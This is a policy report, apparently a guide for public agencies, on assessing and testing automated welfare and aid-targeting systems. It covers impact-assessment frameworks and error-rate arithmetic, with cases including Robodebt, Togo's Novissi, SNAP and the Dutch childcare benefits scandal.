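A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported in July 2023. In a preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes found it remarkable "how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring the Scheme’s legality". She concluded that the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. She also found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, and that the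 government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then. The scheme continued for almost three more years, despite repeated tribunal decisions against averaging.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while officials were drafting the proposal, and in 2017 the other had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The Commission cleared the other four people it investigated, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct.

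The government needed a rule that legal advice must reach the people who approve a project. It had already taken advice on Robodebt, and the advice was right, so a rule that agencies must take advice would not have prevented the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that any legal advice on the point go with it to ministers and other agencies. It also wanted departments to document the assumptions behind the savings they expect from checks on benefit recipients. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since implemented the recommendations on the budget process.

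These reforms address hidden advice more than bad arithmetic. An official with a year of payslips from fifty benefit recipients could probably have exposed the error in a day or two, without legal training.

### When the prediction stands for the wrong thing

Robodebt used average income in place of fortnightly income, which people could at least document. Poverty programmes often have to estimate income because no record of it exists. Jordan's National Aid Fund runs a cash-transfer programme called Takaful with World Bank financing. Many applicants work informally, so the Fund's algorithm uses 57 social and economic indicators, including electricity use, water use and car ownership, to estimate how poor families are and rank them.

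Human Rights Watch criticised these stand-ins for poverty in *Automated Neglect*, its 2023 report on the programme. Each indicator may be associated with wealth across the population and still be misleading about a particular family. A better-off family may use more electricity because it has more appliances, but a poor family may also use a lot because its refrigerator is old and its home is badly insulated. A car can be a sign of wealth in the capital but the only way to fetch water in a remote village.

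A ranking with a cut-off makes such errors more serious. If the money runs out after the 100,000th family, the next family receives nothing, even if their estimated incomes differ by far less than the likely error in either estimate.

Supporters of targeting usually argue that budgets are limited. A programme with $10 million a month can give 100,000 families $100 each or a million families $10 each, and $10 may not change much for anyone. Human Rights Watch favours moving towards universal support, which would avoid the ranking but cost far more at the same level of payment. A limited budget is a reasonable argument for giving priority to the poorest, but it is not evidence that electricity bills identify them. To test that, the agency would have to visit a random sample of applicants, measure their living standards properly and compare the results with the ranking.

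In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan object more broadly to software that predicts what will happen to an individual and bases a decision about that person on the prediction. They argue that such systems share faults that better engineering often cannot remove. The outcome an agency can record is rarely exactly the one it cares about, and people's lives are hard to predict. Even an accurate prediction may not show what to do. A score may correctly identify a tenant who will fall behind with the rent without showing whether money, debt advice or a repaired boiler would help. They argue that the people who propose such a system should have to justify it, rather than critics having to prove it harmful.

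One reply is that officials make predictions too, often from prejudice or a bad mood, and leave no record that anyone can test. A fair assessment would therefore compare the software with the officials it would replace or advise. This reply is strong where such a comparison exists, but agencies often buy a system without first measuring how well their staff make these decisions.

The objection also applies more strongly to some uses than to others. In the cash-aid example, a flag for possible double registration is much easier to defend than a score for future self-reliance, provided that someone checks the flag before suspending the family. A caseworker can find out whether a family has registered twice, but nobody can confirm, before the payments stop, whether it will be able to support itself next year.

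### What the frameworks require in writing

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess how a high-risk AI system may affect fundamental rights before they first use it. This applies to most of the high-risk systems on the Act's list. The organisations must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harm those people may suffer. They must also describe the human oversight and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They then notify the national supervisory authority of the results.

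These headings largely take the system's purpose as given. They do not directly require a deployer to check whether a score measures what matters under the benefits law, or whether a telephone call would do instead. Article 27 also lets a deployer rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, including one by the supplier. This saves a ministry work, but the supplier's assessment may describe another country's claimants.

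The American memorandum M-25-21 focuses more on whether the system is worth having. For high-impact AI, a federal agency must write an assessment that documents the intended purpose and expected benefit, the quality and suitability of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and the costs. The assessment must also include the results of an independent review and a plan for reassessment.

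Canada's questionnaire covers the reasons for automating, the vulnerability of the people affected, and how long a decision's effects last and whether they can be reversed. Departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage, before they develop or buy anything. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the lawyers can help confirm that the programme has the authority to go ahead. Departments must publish the questionnaire's final results on the government's open data portal in English and French. The score determines which safeguards a system needs, but even the highest score does not forbid the system.

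The UN guidance has five steps: one makes someone responsible for human rights risks, and the other four, from identifying harm to accounting for it, come from the Guiding Principles. If a body can do nothing about a harm, OHCHR's draft advises it only to "consider not proceeding". The draft also suggests that UN bodies start discussing which technologies are too dangerous to use at all. UNHCR's summary of the guidance notes that communication does not necessarily require formal reporting, so an agency could follow all five steps and publish little.

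### Decision gates and grounds for refusal

SAFE AI goes furthest in telling an organisation when to stop. It has decision gates, points at which a project may not continue until a body separate from the project team has approved it. The first comes before the organisation commits to AI, and the second before it starts development. McElhinney and colleagues set four red lines for the first gate. The organisation must not proceed if it cannot prevent the system from:

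- creating or materially increasing risks to people's protection or safety
- spreading dangerous misinformation at scale
- excluding particular groups in ways that nobody can detect and correct
- making the organisation dependent on suppliers in a way that compromises its independence or exposes it unacceptably in a conflict

The organisation should also refuse to proceed if people have no meaningful way to challenge the system, if no named person or function is accountable for it, or if it uses data in ways people would not have agreed to and the organisation cannot fix this. It should also refuse if AI would replace human judgement where that judgement matters, or if the main reason for using the system is cost pressure, urgency or a donor's wishes. Cost pressure would have counted against Robodebt, since the Royal Commission described a drive for savings that put pressure on officials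 at every level.

An organisation should also not proceed if the system would significantly affect people who cannot opt out, but this rule is harder to apply. Families who depend on cash aid can rarely opt out of the process that decides who gets it, so a literal reading would rule out almost every system for targeting aid. Yet SAFE AI's own tiers allow AI to influence targeting, with safeguards. In practice, an agency will probably have to offer a real alternative, such as a review by a caseworker who does not see the system's output, and argue that this deals with the problem.

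At the second gate, the organisation should stop if the system cannot work well enough in the languages people speak, or if the affected communities have had no meaningful influence on the design. An organisation that refuses a system should record why, what it will do instead, and what would have to change before it reconsidered. McElhinney and colleagues count a documented refusal as a success, which gives staff some protection when a donor or director asks why the project has produced nothing.

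### Do assessments become paperwork?

A common criticism is that officials fill in the form after they have made the decision. Canada is the best place to examine this because a directive covering about 97 institutions requires them to publish their assessments. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, counted only 22 published assessments by August 2024, more than four years after the duty began for new systems. Nearly half came from the immigration department. The public record is therefore thin, but this does not prove that departments broke the rules, because older systems are exempt until someone significantly modifies them.

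Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials who oversee the process, told Kaye that the assessments had improved over five years but still varied in quality. IT departments often ran the early ones, and Deshaies doubted that technical staff without a background in law or human rights could do the job properly. Departments also score themselves. Kaye warns that a numerical score can create risks if people misread it, since a low number may look like a finding that the system is safe.

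The published documents have nonetheless been useful to people outside government. Kaye describes them as the main public source on the systems the immigration department uses to sort applications. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who has criticised the process, was surprised that the department had published an extra analysis, by gender and age, of a tool for sorting work-permit applications. The analysis helped him and other lawyers discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants. Lawyers had requested such analyses before with little success.

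Tao's experience shows that an assessment can help after launch even if it changed nothing beforehand. It is much harder to tell whether Canada's questionnaire prevents bad systems. Departments publish the final version shortly before a system goes into use, so a project they abandon during design may leave no public trace. The 22 published assessments would look the same whether the questionnaire had ended many bad proposals or none. If agencies also published the records of refusal that SAFE AI asks for, outsiders could begin to count the rejected proposals.

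## Measuring how often the system is wrong

After a proposal passes the impact assessment, the agency can still only guess how well the software will work. It needs fallibility testing to find out how often, for whom and under what conditions the system is wrong. This testing is mostly counting, but the same results can produce a score of 95% or 25%, depending on which counts the agency uses to calculate it.

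### The four outcomes of a flag

In the cash-aid example, a flag means a household appears to no longer qualify. A flag can be right or wrong, and so can the lack of one, so each household falls into one of four groups. Suppose the system flags 80% of the 2,000 ineligible households and 5% of the 98,000 eligible ones.

| | Ineligible | Eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 true positives (TP) | 4,900 false positives (FP) | 6,500 |
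| Not flagged | 400 false negatives (FN) | 93,100 true negatives (TN) | 93,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The usual measures all come from these four numbers:

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of ineligible households that the system flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of eligible households that the system flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 5% |
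| Precision | Share of flags that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 24.6% |
| Accuracy | Share of all households that the system sorts correctly | (TP + TN) / total | 94.7% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy and a 5% false positive rate for a system whose flags are wrong three times out of four. Accuracy is the least useful of the four measures here, because 98% of the households are eligible and software that never flagged anyone would therefore be 98% accurate.

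Aid agencies more often speak of exclusion and inclusion errors. *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (2025), a study of Indonesia, defines exclusion error as FN / (TP + FN) and inclusion error as FP / (TP + FP). In these formulas, a "positive" is a household selected to receive aid. In the cash-aid example, a positive is a household marked for suspension, so false positives are exclusion errors and false negatives are inclusion errors. If the agency suspended every household the system flagged, it would exclude 4,900 of the 98,000 eligible households, an exclusion error of 5%. It would still pay 93,500 households, 400 of them ineligible, an inclusion error of 0.4%. Before the system was introduced, the agency paid every eligible household on the register, and the inclusion error was 2%.

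### How the base rate and the threshold change the result

Most of the wrong flags come from the sheer number of eligible households. Five per cent of 98,000 is far more than 80% of 2,000. The base rate, the share of households that are really ineligible, therefore has a large effect on precision even if the software stays exactly the same:

| Base rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
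| 0.5% | 400 | 4,975 | 7% |
| 2% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |
| 5% | 4,000 | 4,750 | 46% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 20% | 16,000 | 4,000 | 80% |

A precision figure from another programme is therefore of little use unless that programme had a similar base rate. Precision can also fall because a programme improves. If the agency cleans up its register and ineligibility drops from 2% to 0.5%, more than nine flags in ten will be wrong.

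The agency can also change the threshold. A higher one produces fewer wrong flags but misses more ineligible households. With a plausible set of figures for the same 100,000 households, the trade might look like this:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 1% | 1,000 | 980 | 51% |
| Medium | 80% | 5% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |
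| Low | 95% | 20% | 1,900 | 19,600 | 9% |

Moving from the high threshold to the medium one catches 600 more ineligible households but wrongly flags 3,920 more eligible ones. Only 13% of these additional flags are right, well below the 25% average. Moving from medium to low adds 49 wrong flags for every right one. An agency choosing a threshold should look at the additional flags, because those are the ones it gains or loses when it moves the threshold.

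### When one error costs money and the other costs food

An agency has to judge how bad a wrongful suspension is compared with a wrongful payment, because no formula can determine this. Let H be the harm of suspending an eligible household and B the benefit of stopping a payment to an ineligible one. Suspending flagged households does more good than harm only if precision, the share of flagged households that are ineligible, is greater than H / (H + B).

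If the agency considers a wrongful suspension ten times as bad as a wrongful payment, it needs a precision of at least 10/11, or about 91%, to justify suspending people on the flag alone. Precision is far below that at all three thresholds. At the medium threshold, these suspensions would be justified only if leaving a family without food money were less than a third as bad as paying a household that no longer qualifies, a position few aid agencies would want to defend in public.

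The calculation changes if a flag leads to a phone call and payments continue in the meantime. A wrong flag then takes some staff time and causes the family some worry. At half an hour each, 6,500 flags would take 3,250 hours, or about a month's work for 20 caseworkers. The agency can compare that staff time with the payments it expects to stop. This assumes that human oversight works and caseworkers catch the wrong flags.

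Some wrongful suspensions also do more harm than others. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) studies a measure that squares the gap between the poverty line and a household's income after any aid. A household $4 a day below the line counts four times as much as one $2 below it. An agency using such a measure might accept slightly more errors overall if fewer of them affected the poorest households.

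### How much testing supports a claim

Suppose a supplier tests its software on 200 eligible households and it wrongly flags none of them. The false positive rate among all eligible households may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of getting n cases right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 200 cases and no errors, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 1.5%. Across 98,000 eligible households, that could mean 1,470 wrong flags.

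Suppose the software wrongly flags 10 of the 200, or 5%. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or about 3 percentage points either way. The agency should then expect a rate between 2% and 8%, or 1,960 to 7,840 wrongly flagged families. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 1,800 cases.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because it depends on ineligible households, which are rare. A random sample of 200 households from the register would contain about four of them. To find 200 ineligible households, the agency would have to investigate about 10,000 households thoroughly, and its estimate of sensitivity would still be uncertain by five or six percentage points.

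These formulas also assume that the test cases are independent, were drawn at random from the population the system will be used on, and were not used to develop the software. A supplier's demonstration may not meet any of these assumptions. In M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget encourages American agencies to check that suppliers have not trained their systems on the test data. Software can score very well on cases it has effectively memorised and then do badly on new ones.

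### Why past records mislead

The easiest test is to run the software on old cases and compare its flags with the recorded outcomes. But agencies usually know the outcome only for the people they investigated, and they did not choose those people at random.

Suppose last year caseworkers investigated 3,000 households after tip-offs and found 900 of them ineligible. The base rate in these files is 30%, compared with 2% on the whole register. With the same sensitivity of 80% and false positive rate of 5%, the software would flag 720 of these households correctly and 105 wrongly. Its precision would be 87% on these files but would fall to 25% once it went live on the whole register.

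Even the sensitivity figure may be wrong. If investigators rarely visited one district, the ineligible households there are missing from the records, so the test cannot count the ones the software missed. Some agencies make this worse by recording every household they never investigated as eligible, so the test counts a correct flag on one of those households as a mistake.

A recorded finding may itself be wrong. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment benefit fraud in its first two years. A later state review of 22,000 fraud determinations found that 93% did not involve fraud, a precision of 7%. Anyone who tested a new system against the original determinations would have counted its correct disagreements as errors.

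Random checks solve much of this problem. The agency investigates randomly chosen households, both flagged and unflagged, so it can estimate how many ineligible households the system misses, which it could not do from the old files. Suppose it checks 500 flagged households and 1,000 unflagged ones. It should find about 123 ineligible households among the flagged ones, which gives a good estimate of precision, and about four among the unflagged ones. Scaling up to all 93,500 unflagged households, the agency would estimate that the system misses nearly 400, but by chance alone the true number could be anywhere from about 100 to 950. Sensitivity could therefore be as low as 63% or as high as 94%.

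Such checks intrude on people whom nobody suspects of anything, so the agency should keep the sample no larger than it needs and continue paying everyone in it during the check.

A shadow run works well alongside random checks. The agency runs the system on live cases for a few months without letting its output affect anyone. Caseworkers decide as usual and do not see the flags. The agency then compares the households the system would have suspended with those that caseworkers did suspend. This comparison measures only how often the software agrees with the staff, so the agency also investigates the disagreements. It should investigate a sample of the agreements too, because the system and the caseworkers may both have missed the same family that moved away without telling anyone.

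Shadow runs use the current population instead of a selected set of old files, and they measure the existing process on the same cases. They cannot show how caseworkers will respond to the flags. A pilot can, but it affects real people. M-25-21 nonetheless exempts pilots from its minimum practices if they are small and short, the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt in or out where possible. Even then, the practices apply "where practicable". An agency that has a choice should therefore do the shadow run first.

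### Phone data in Togo and Bangladesh

An error rate means little until the agency compares it with the error rate of the process the system would replace. The best-known example in humanitarian work comes from Togo, where the government had no register of who was poor when it launched an emergency cash programme, Novissi, in April 2020. When it expanded the programme to rural areas, it wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons (the smallest administrative units), and had enough money for 29% of the people there.

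In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe how they helped to select the recipients and then measured the errors. They used wealth estimates based on satellite images to find the poorest cantons, then surveyed a sample of phone subscribers and trained a model to predict poverty from patterns of phone use. They compared the model with other ways of choosing the same number of people. For the rural programme they used a 2020 phone survey of 8,915 subscribers, and for a hypothetical national programme they used an earlier household survey.

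| Method | Exclusion error, rural programme | Exclusion error, national simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone data with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Informal occupations, the programme's original rule | 78% | 76% |
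| Proxy means test | No data | 37% |

Each method selects as many people as there are poor people, so everyone wrongly selected takes a poor person's place, and the inclusion and exclusion errors are equal. The phone model missed more than half of the poorest people in the rural programme, but every alternative available to the government there missed more. A proxy means test, which estimates living standards from household facts such as assets and family size, would probably have done much better, but Togo did not have the data for one and could not easily collect it during a pandemic.

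The phone survey could not measure consumption, so the rural figures define "poor" using a proxy means test that captured about 48% of the variation in consumption. Some of the apparent errors may come from the test itself. Precision also fell by 10–14% when the model or the phone data was about 18 months old, which nearly cancelled the advantage over selecting people by where they live.

The 53% also leaves out people who never reached the model. Only about 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded. Multiplying these shares by the 47% of poor people the model identified suggests that the programme reached about one in seven of the people it was meant for. This estimate is rough, and the real share may well be higher, because the same people often failed at several steps. But an agency that tests only its model could miss most of its exclusion error.

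A later field evaluation was less favourable to phone data. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) studied a cash programme for the poorest 21% of households in part of southern Bangladesh, measuring consumption directly in 5,006 households. The phone model identified 32% of the poorest households, compared with 26% for meetings of local residents and 52% for a proxy means test. A lottery would have identified 21%. GiveDirectly, the charity that ran the programme with the government, writes that phone targeting "matched survey-based methods", which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

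Phone data may still be the better choice despite being less accurate, because it costs less. In slides on the Bangladesh study, Blumenstock, Aiken and colleagues put the cost of the proxy means test at $1.25 per household screened, and the typical cost elsewhere at about $4. Screening one more household with phone data costs almost nothing. They estimate that phone data does more good overall if the programme's whole budget is below about $4 per household screened, or below $15 if the test costs the typical $4. With a larger budget, the proxy means test is worth paying for.

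Accuracy also depends on what the agency wants to predict. Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, tested models that use phone data in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. The correlation between predicted and actual household assets ranged from 0.20 in Afghanistan to 0.59 in Togo, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. For food security, it was between 0.04 and 0.17. An agency that wants to find hungry families should not rely on a model validated only on wealth.

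Suppliers often summarise performance as an AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. For a model that identifies poor households, the AUC is the probability that it ranks a random poor household as poorer than a random household that is not poor. Random guessing scores 0.5. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review, reports an AUC of 0.68 for phone data in an Afghan programme, 0.73 for a list of household assets, and 0.78 for phone and survey data together. In rural Togo, a model with a similar AUC of 0.70 had an exclusion error of 53%, so an agency should always ask for the error rates at the threshold it plans to use.

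Existing methods often do badly too. Research published by the Church of Sweden examined programmes and registries aimed at the poorest quarter or less of their intended group. The best, Brazil's Bolsa Família, excluded 44% of the people it was meant to reach, and the worst, a Rwandan programme that relied on community selection, excluded 97%. These figures come from different countries and use different definitions of poverty, so they are not enough to determine which method an agency should choose. But with error rates this high, it is unreasonable to reject software merely because it makes many mistakes.

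### The case for automation: medical diagnosis

There is evidence from medicine that software can outperform professionals. King and Nori (2025) report in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that Microsoft's system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A panel of 21 American and British physicians got 19.9% right, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes the test, which used 304 difficult cases. The physician or AI system began with a short summary of each case and had to ask for every further detail.

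If a fair test showed a gap like that, an agency that kept its existing process would be choosing to make more errors. Due diligence can therefore find that staff perform worse than the software, as well as the reverse, and it should include the harm from delaying a better system.

The test probably overstates the system's lead over ordinary practice. As The Stack pointed out, the physicians had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, which doctors normally have. They would probably have done better with that help.

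A benefits office cannot simply reuse these figures. The published cases have a confirmed diagnosis, whereas an office often has no reliable record of who was eligible. Nearly all the published cases also involve a real and unusual illness, so they are a poor test of how often a system raises a false alarm about a healthy person, and false alarms are the main problem in the cash-aid example. The office would have to run its own comparison, giving caseworkers the files, phone and time they have on an ordinary day.

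### Food assistance in the United States

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps about 36 million Americans buy food, is a rare benefits system that regularly measures its own errors. States together review about 50,000 sampled case files a year, and the federal Department of Agriculture (USDA) reviews about half of those again, according to Fox 5 NY. USDA (2026) put the national payment error rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion. The previous year's rate was 10.93%, according to USDA (2025), which noted that the error rate does not measure fraud.

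The 10.62% error rate is a share of dollars, not of households, and it adds overpayments and underpayments together. Maryland's rate of 13.64% in fiscal 2024, for example, consisted of 8.85% in overpayments and 4.79% in underpayments, according to the online dashboard *Do states accurately determine eligibility and benefits?* In 2025, the rate excluded errors of up to $57. It also excludes eligible people whom a state wrongly turned away.

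That last omission matters more now because a 2025 federal law ties states' SNAP costs to their error rates. States with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5, 10 or 15% of their SNAP benefits, in most cases from October 2027. Until now, the federal government has paid for all SNAP benefits. A state that distributes $1 billion a year could owe $150 million. All but ten states were over 6% in fiscal 2025, according to Payments Dive.

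A state can lower its rate by calculating payments more carefully, or by demanding so much paperwork that people with complicated incomes give up or are refused, since a household that gets nothing cannot be overpaid. A separate measure covers wrongful denials, but it does not affect the new charges. In the terms of the cash-aid example, states now have a strong financial reason to reduce inclusion error and a much weaker one to avoid exclusion error.

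Sampling also makes the error rates uncertain. If the 50,000 files are spread roughly evenly, each state reviews about 1,000. For a simple share of cases, a 6% result from 1,000 files has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, and a rate based on dollars may be even less certain. A state near the threshold could owe tens of millions of dollars because of which files it happened to draw. The American Public Human Services Association (APHSA, 2026), which represents state agencies, warns that the rates can fluctuate significantly.

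Several states use AI to find errors before federal reviewers do. Michigan's system, MiCARA, checks cases before approval. Blake reports that it reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors. That is less than $9 per case. The state has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a correct case, so outsiders cannot calculate its precision. Given what happened with MiDAS, Michigan ought to publish that figure first.

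Nevada spent about $1 million on a system that ranks cases by risk. Its supplier, SAS, reported that the system helped caseworkers find $130,000 a month in overpayments during the first two months. At that rate, the system would pay for itself in about eight months. The state says the system has not led to wrongful denials or delays. To support that claim, the state would need to check a random sample of denied and delayed cases. It should also count the underpayments the system finds. West Virginia has bought the same technology for nearly $900,000, and Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning.

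### What the frameworks demand in numbers

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their use. The supplier's instructions must state the level of accuracy and how it was measured. Article 9 requires suppliers to test against measures and thresholds they set beforehand. Neither article sets a number. A supplier could state an accuracy of 94.7% for the cash-aid system without stating that three in four flags are wrong, so the ministry should ask for all four counts and the base rate in the test.

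M-25-21 requires federal agencies themselves to test high-impact AI before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If the supplier will not share its code, model or data, the agency must still test the system, for example by giving it cases and observing the output. The agency's impact assessment must compare the expected benefit with existing processes, which comes close to requiring the kind of comparison made in Togo. However, the agency may support the expected benefit with "qualitative analysis" instead of specific metrics, so it might never count its own staff's errors. The Office of Management and Budget also requires agencies to plan for stopping a system that does not perform at an "appropriate level", but it does not define that level.

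SAFE AI prescribes no test method. McElhinney and colleagues tell organisations to follow their existing practices and, where feasible, to set indicative thresholds for acceptable performance. But before final approval, the organisation must document the specific measures and threshold values that count as acceptable in its setting. If its own results differ from the supplier's claims, it should ask for an explanation or a repair, and it must halt deployment if the difference makes the system unsafe.

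None of the three sets a maximum error rate, and for good reason. A 5% false positive rate may be tolerable when a flag leads to a phone call but indefensible when it stops a family's food benefits, so a single legal limit would be too strict for the first use or too lax for the second. But without a legal limit, an agency can see its test results first and then decide that they are acceptable. It can avoid this by writing down its limits before the test, one for wrongful suspensions and another for missed cases. It needs both because a limit that leaves out wrongful refusals, as SNAP's 6% threshold does, gives the agency a reason to refuse more people.

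## Testing on the people and conditions the system will meet

A system can stay within an agency's error limits and still fail one group badly, because the limits apply to an average. In the cash-aid example, the software wrongly flags 4,900 of the 98,000 eligible households, or 5%. Suppose 5,000 of the eligible households fled from a neighbouring region and speak another language, and 1,500 of the 4,900 wrongly flagged households are in this group. Their false positive rate is then 30%, compared with 3.7% for the other 93,000.

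To find this, the agency has to count right and wrong flags separately for each group. An ordinary random sample of 1,000 eligible households would include only about 50 from the displaced group, and a rate measured on 50 households could easily be 12 points too high or too low. The agency should therefore sample small groups more heavily. It should also name the groups before it sees any results, because anyone who compares enough groups will find one that, by chance, looks badly treated.

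### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check. The model was a self-learning algorithm with dozens of indicators, including whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, according to the data protection authority's decision to fine the finance minister (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). Applicants without Dutch nationality who also matched other indicators were more likely to face a manual check.

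The office had added the indicator because of what its earlier checks found, but those findings may partly have reflected where staff had looked most closely.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the office had used nationality in the model unlawfully from at least March 2016 to October 2018, because a less intrusive method was available. It also found this discriminatory, because the office had no objective justification for treating people differently by nationality. It reached the same two conclusions about the office's use of nationality in searches for organised fraud. The office had also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities that it did not need. More than 1.4 million people were still registered as dual nationals in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

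The fines came to €2.75 million. The minister accepted the findings and admitted that the office had not properly substantiated the nationality indicator. The finance ministry later received a separate €3.7 million fine for a blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters (DutchNews.nl, *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist*, 2022).

The scandal brought down the Dutch government in 2021. By the end of 2025, officials had recognised 43,753 of the 69,577 parents who applied as victims and awarded them an average of about €40,400 each, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). These figures cover the whole affair and do not show how many of the parents the risk model had selected. They also may not measure the harm exactly. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*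 (2026), the state secretary acknowledged that parliament was right to ask about press reports of possible overcompensation.

The office could have run a simple test with data it already held, comparing how often the model selected Dutch and non-Dutch applicants and how many of those selected had really made a mistake. In *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), Amnesty International called for an immediate ban on using nationality and ethnicity to score people for fraud risk.

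Deleting fields such as nationality from a model would still leave proxies, features that look neutral but correlate with a protected characteristic. A postal code is the standard example, and Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) uses it. An agency that removes nationality therefore still has to test how the model treats people of different nationalities.

### Three measures of equal treatment

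Equal treatment can mean at least three things in such a test. With equal selection rates, the system flags the same share of each group. With equal precision, the same share of flags is correct in each group. With equal false positive rates, the system flags the same share of the people in each group who should not be flagged.

Suppose the cash-aid agency compares two groups of 10,000 households. In group A, 200 households (2%) are ineligible. In group B, 1,000 (10%) are, perhaps because many of its members have found seasonal work. The system makes 160 right flags and 490 wrong ones in group A. The agency could then adjust the system for group B in several ways:

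| Group and adjustment | Right flags | Wrong flags | Selection rate | Precision | False positive rate | Share of ineligible households found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 160 | 490 | 6.5% | 25% | 5.0% | 80% |
| Group B, same error rates as A | 800 | 450 | 12.5% | 64% | 5.0% | 80% |
| Group B, same selection and false positive rates | 200 | 450 | 6.5% | 31% | 5.0% | 20% |
| Group B, same selection rate and precision | 160 | 490 | 6.5% | 25% | 5.4% | 16% |
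| Group B, same precision and false positive rate | 147 | 450 | 6.0% | 25% | 5.0% | 15% |

The agency can match group A on any two of the three measures, but the third will differ. The reason is simple arithmetic. If both groups have selection rate r and precision p, wrong flags make up r(1 − p) of each group. The false positive rate divides that by the share of eligible households, which is 1 minus the base rate b:

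false positive rate = r(1 − p) / (1 − b)

When r and p are the same in both groups but b differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the system never flags a case wrongly.

In the last three rows, the remaining gap between the groups is small, and an agency might well accept it. The larger problem, shown in the final column, is that to match group A on two measures, the system has to miss at least 80% of the ineligible households in group B, compared with 20% in group A.

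The right measure depends on what happens to people who are flagged. If a flag leads to a home visit or stops a payment, the false positive rate matters most, because it measures the risk to people who have done nothing wrong. Precision matters if caseworkers see only the flag and give it the same weight for everyone. Selection rates are useful when the agency does not trust its records of who was ineligible, because calculating them requires only a count of flags.

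None of the three measures is a legal test. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report from the Dutch university TU/e, finds that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure where such measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination, despite several official handbooks. The ruling on childcare benefits depended on whether the office could justify the distinction it made, and a good score on one measure would not have justified it.

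### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew this history when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. The city's caseworkers screen each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, so that there would be fewer investigations and a larger share of them would find errors. It expected the system to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

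The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It chose a type of model whose scores people can trace to individual features, and limited it to 15 features, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. It left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postal codes. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an employee, who checked whether it merited investigation. A second employee investigated, and a third made the final decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry on the system.

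In Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a newsroom that investigates welfare algorithms published an audit of the model. Its figures for the original version show how much depends on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
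| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

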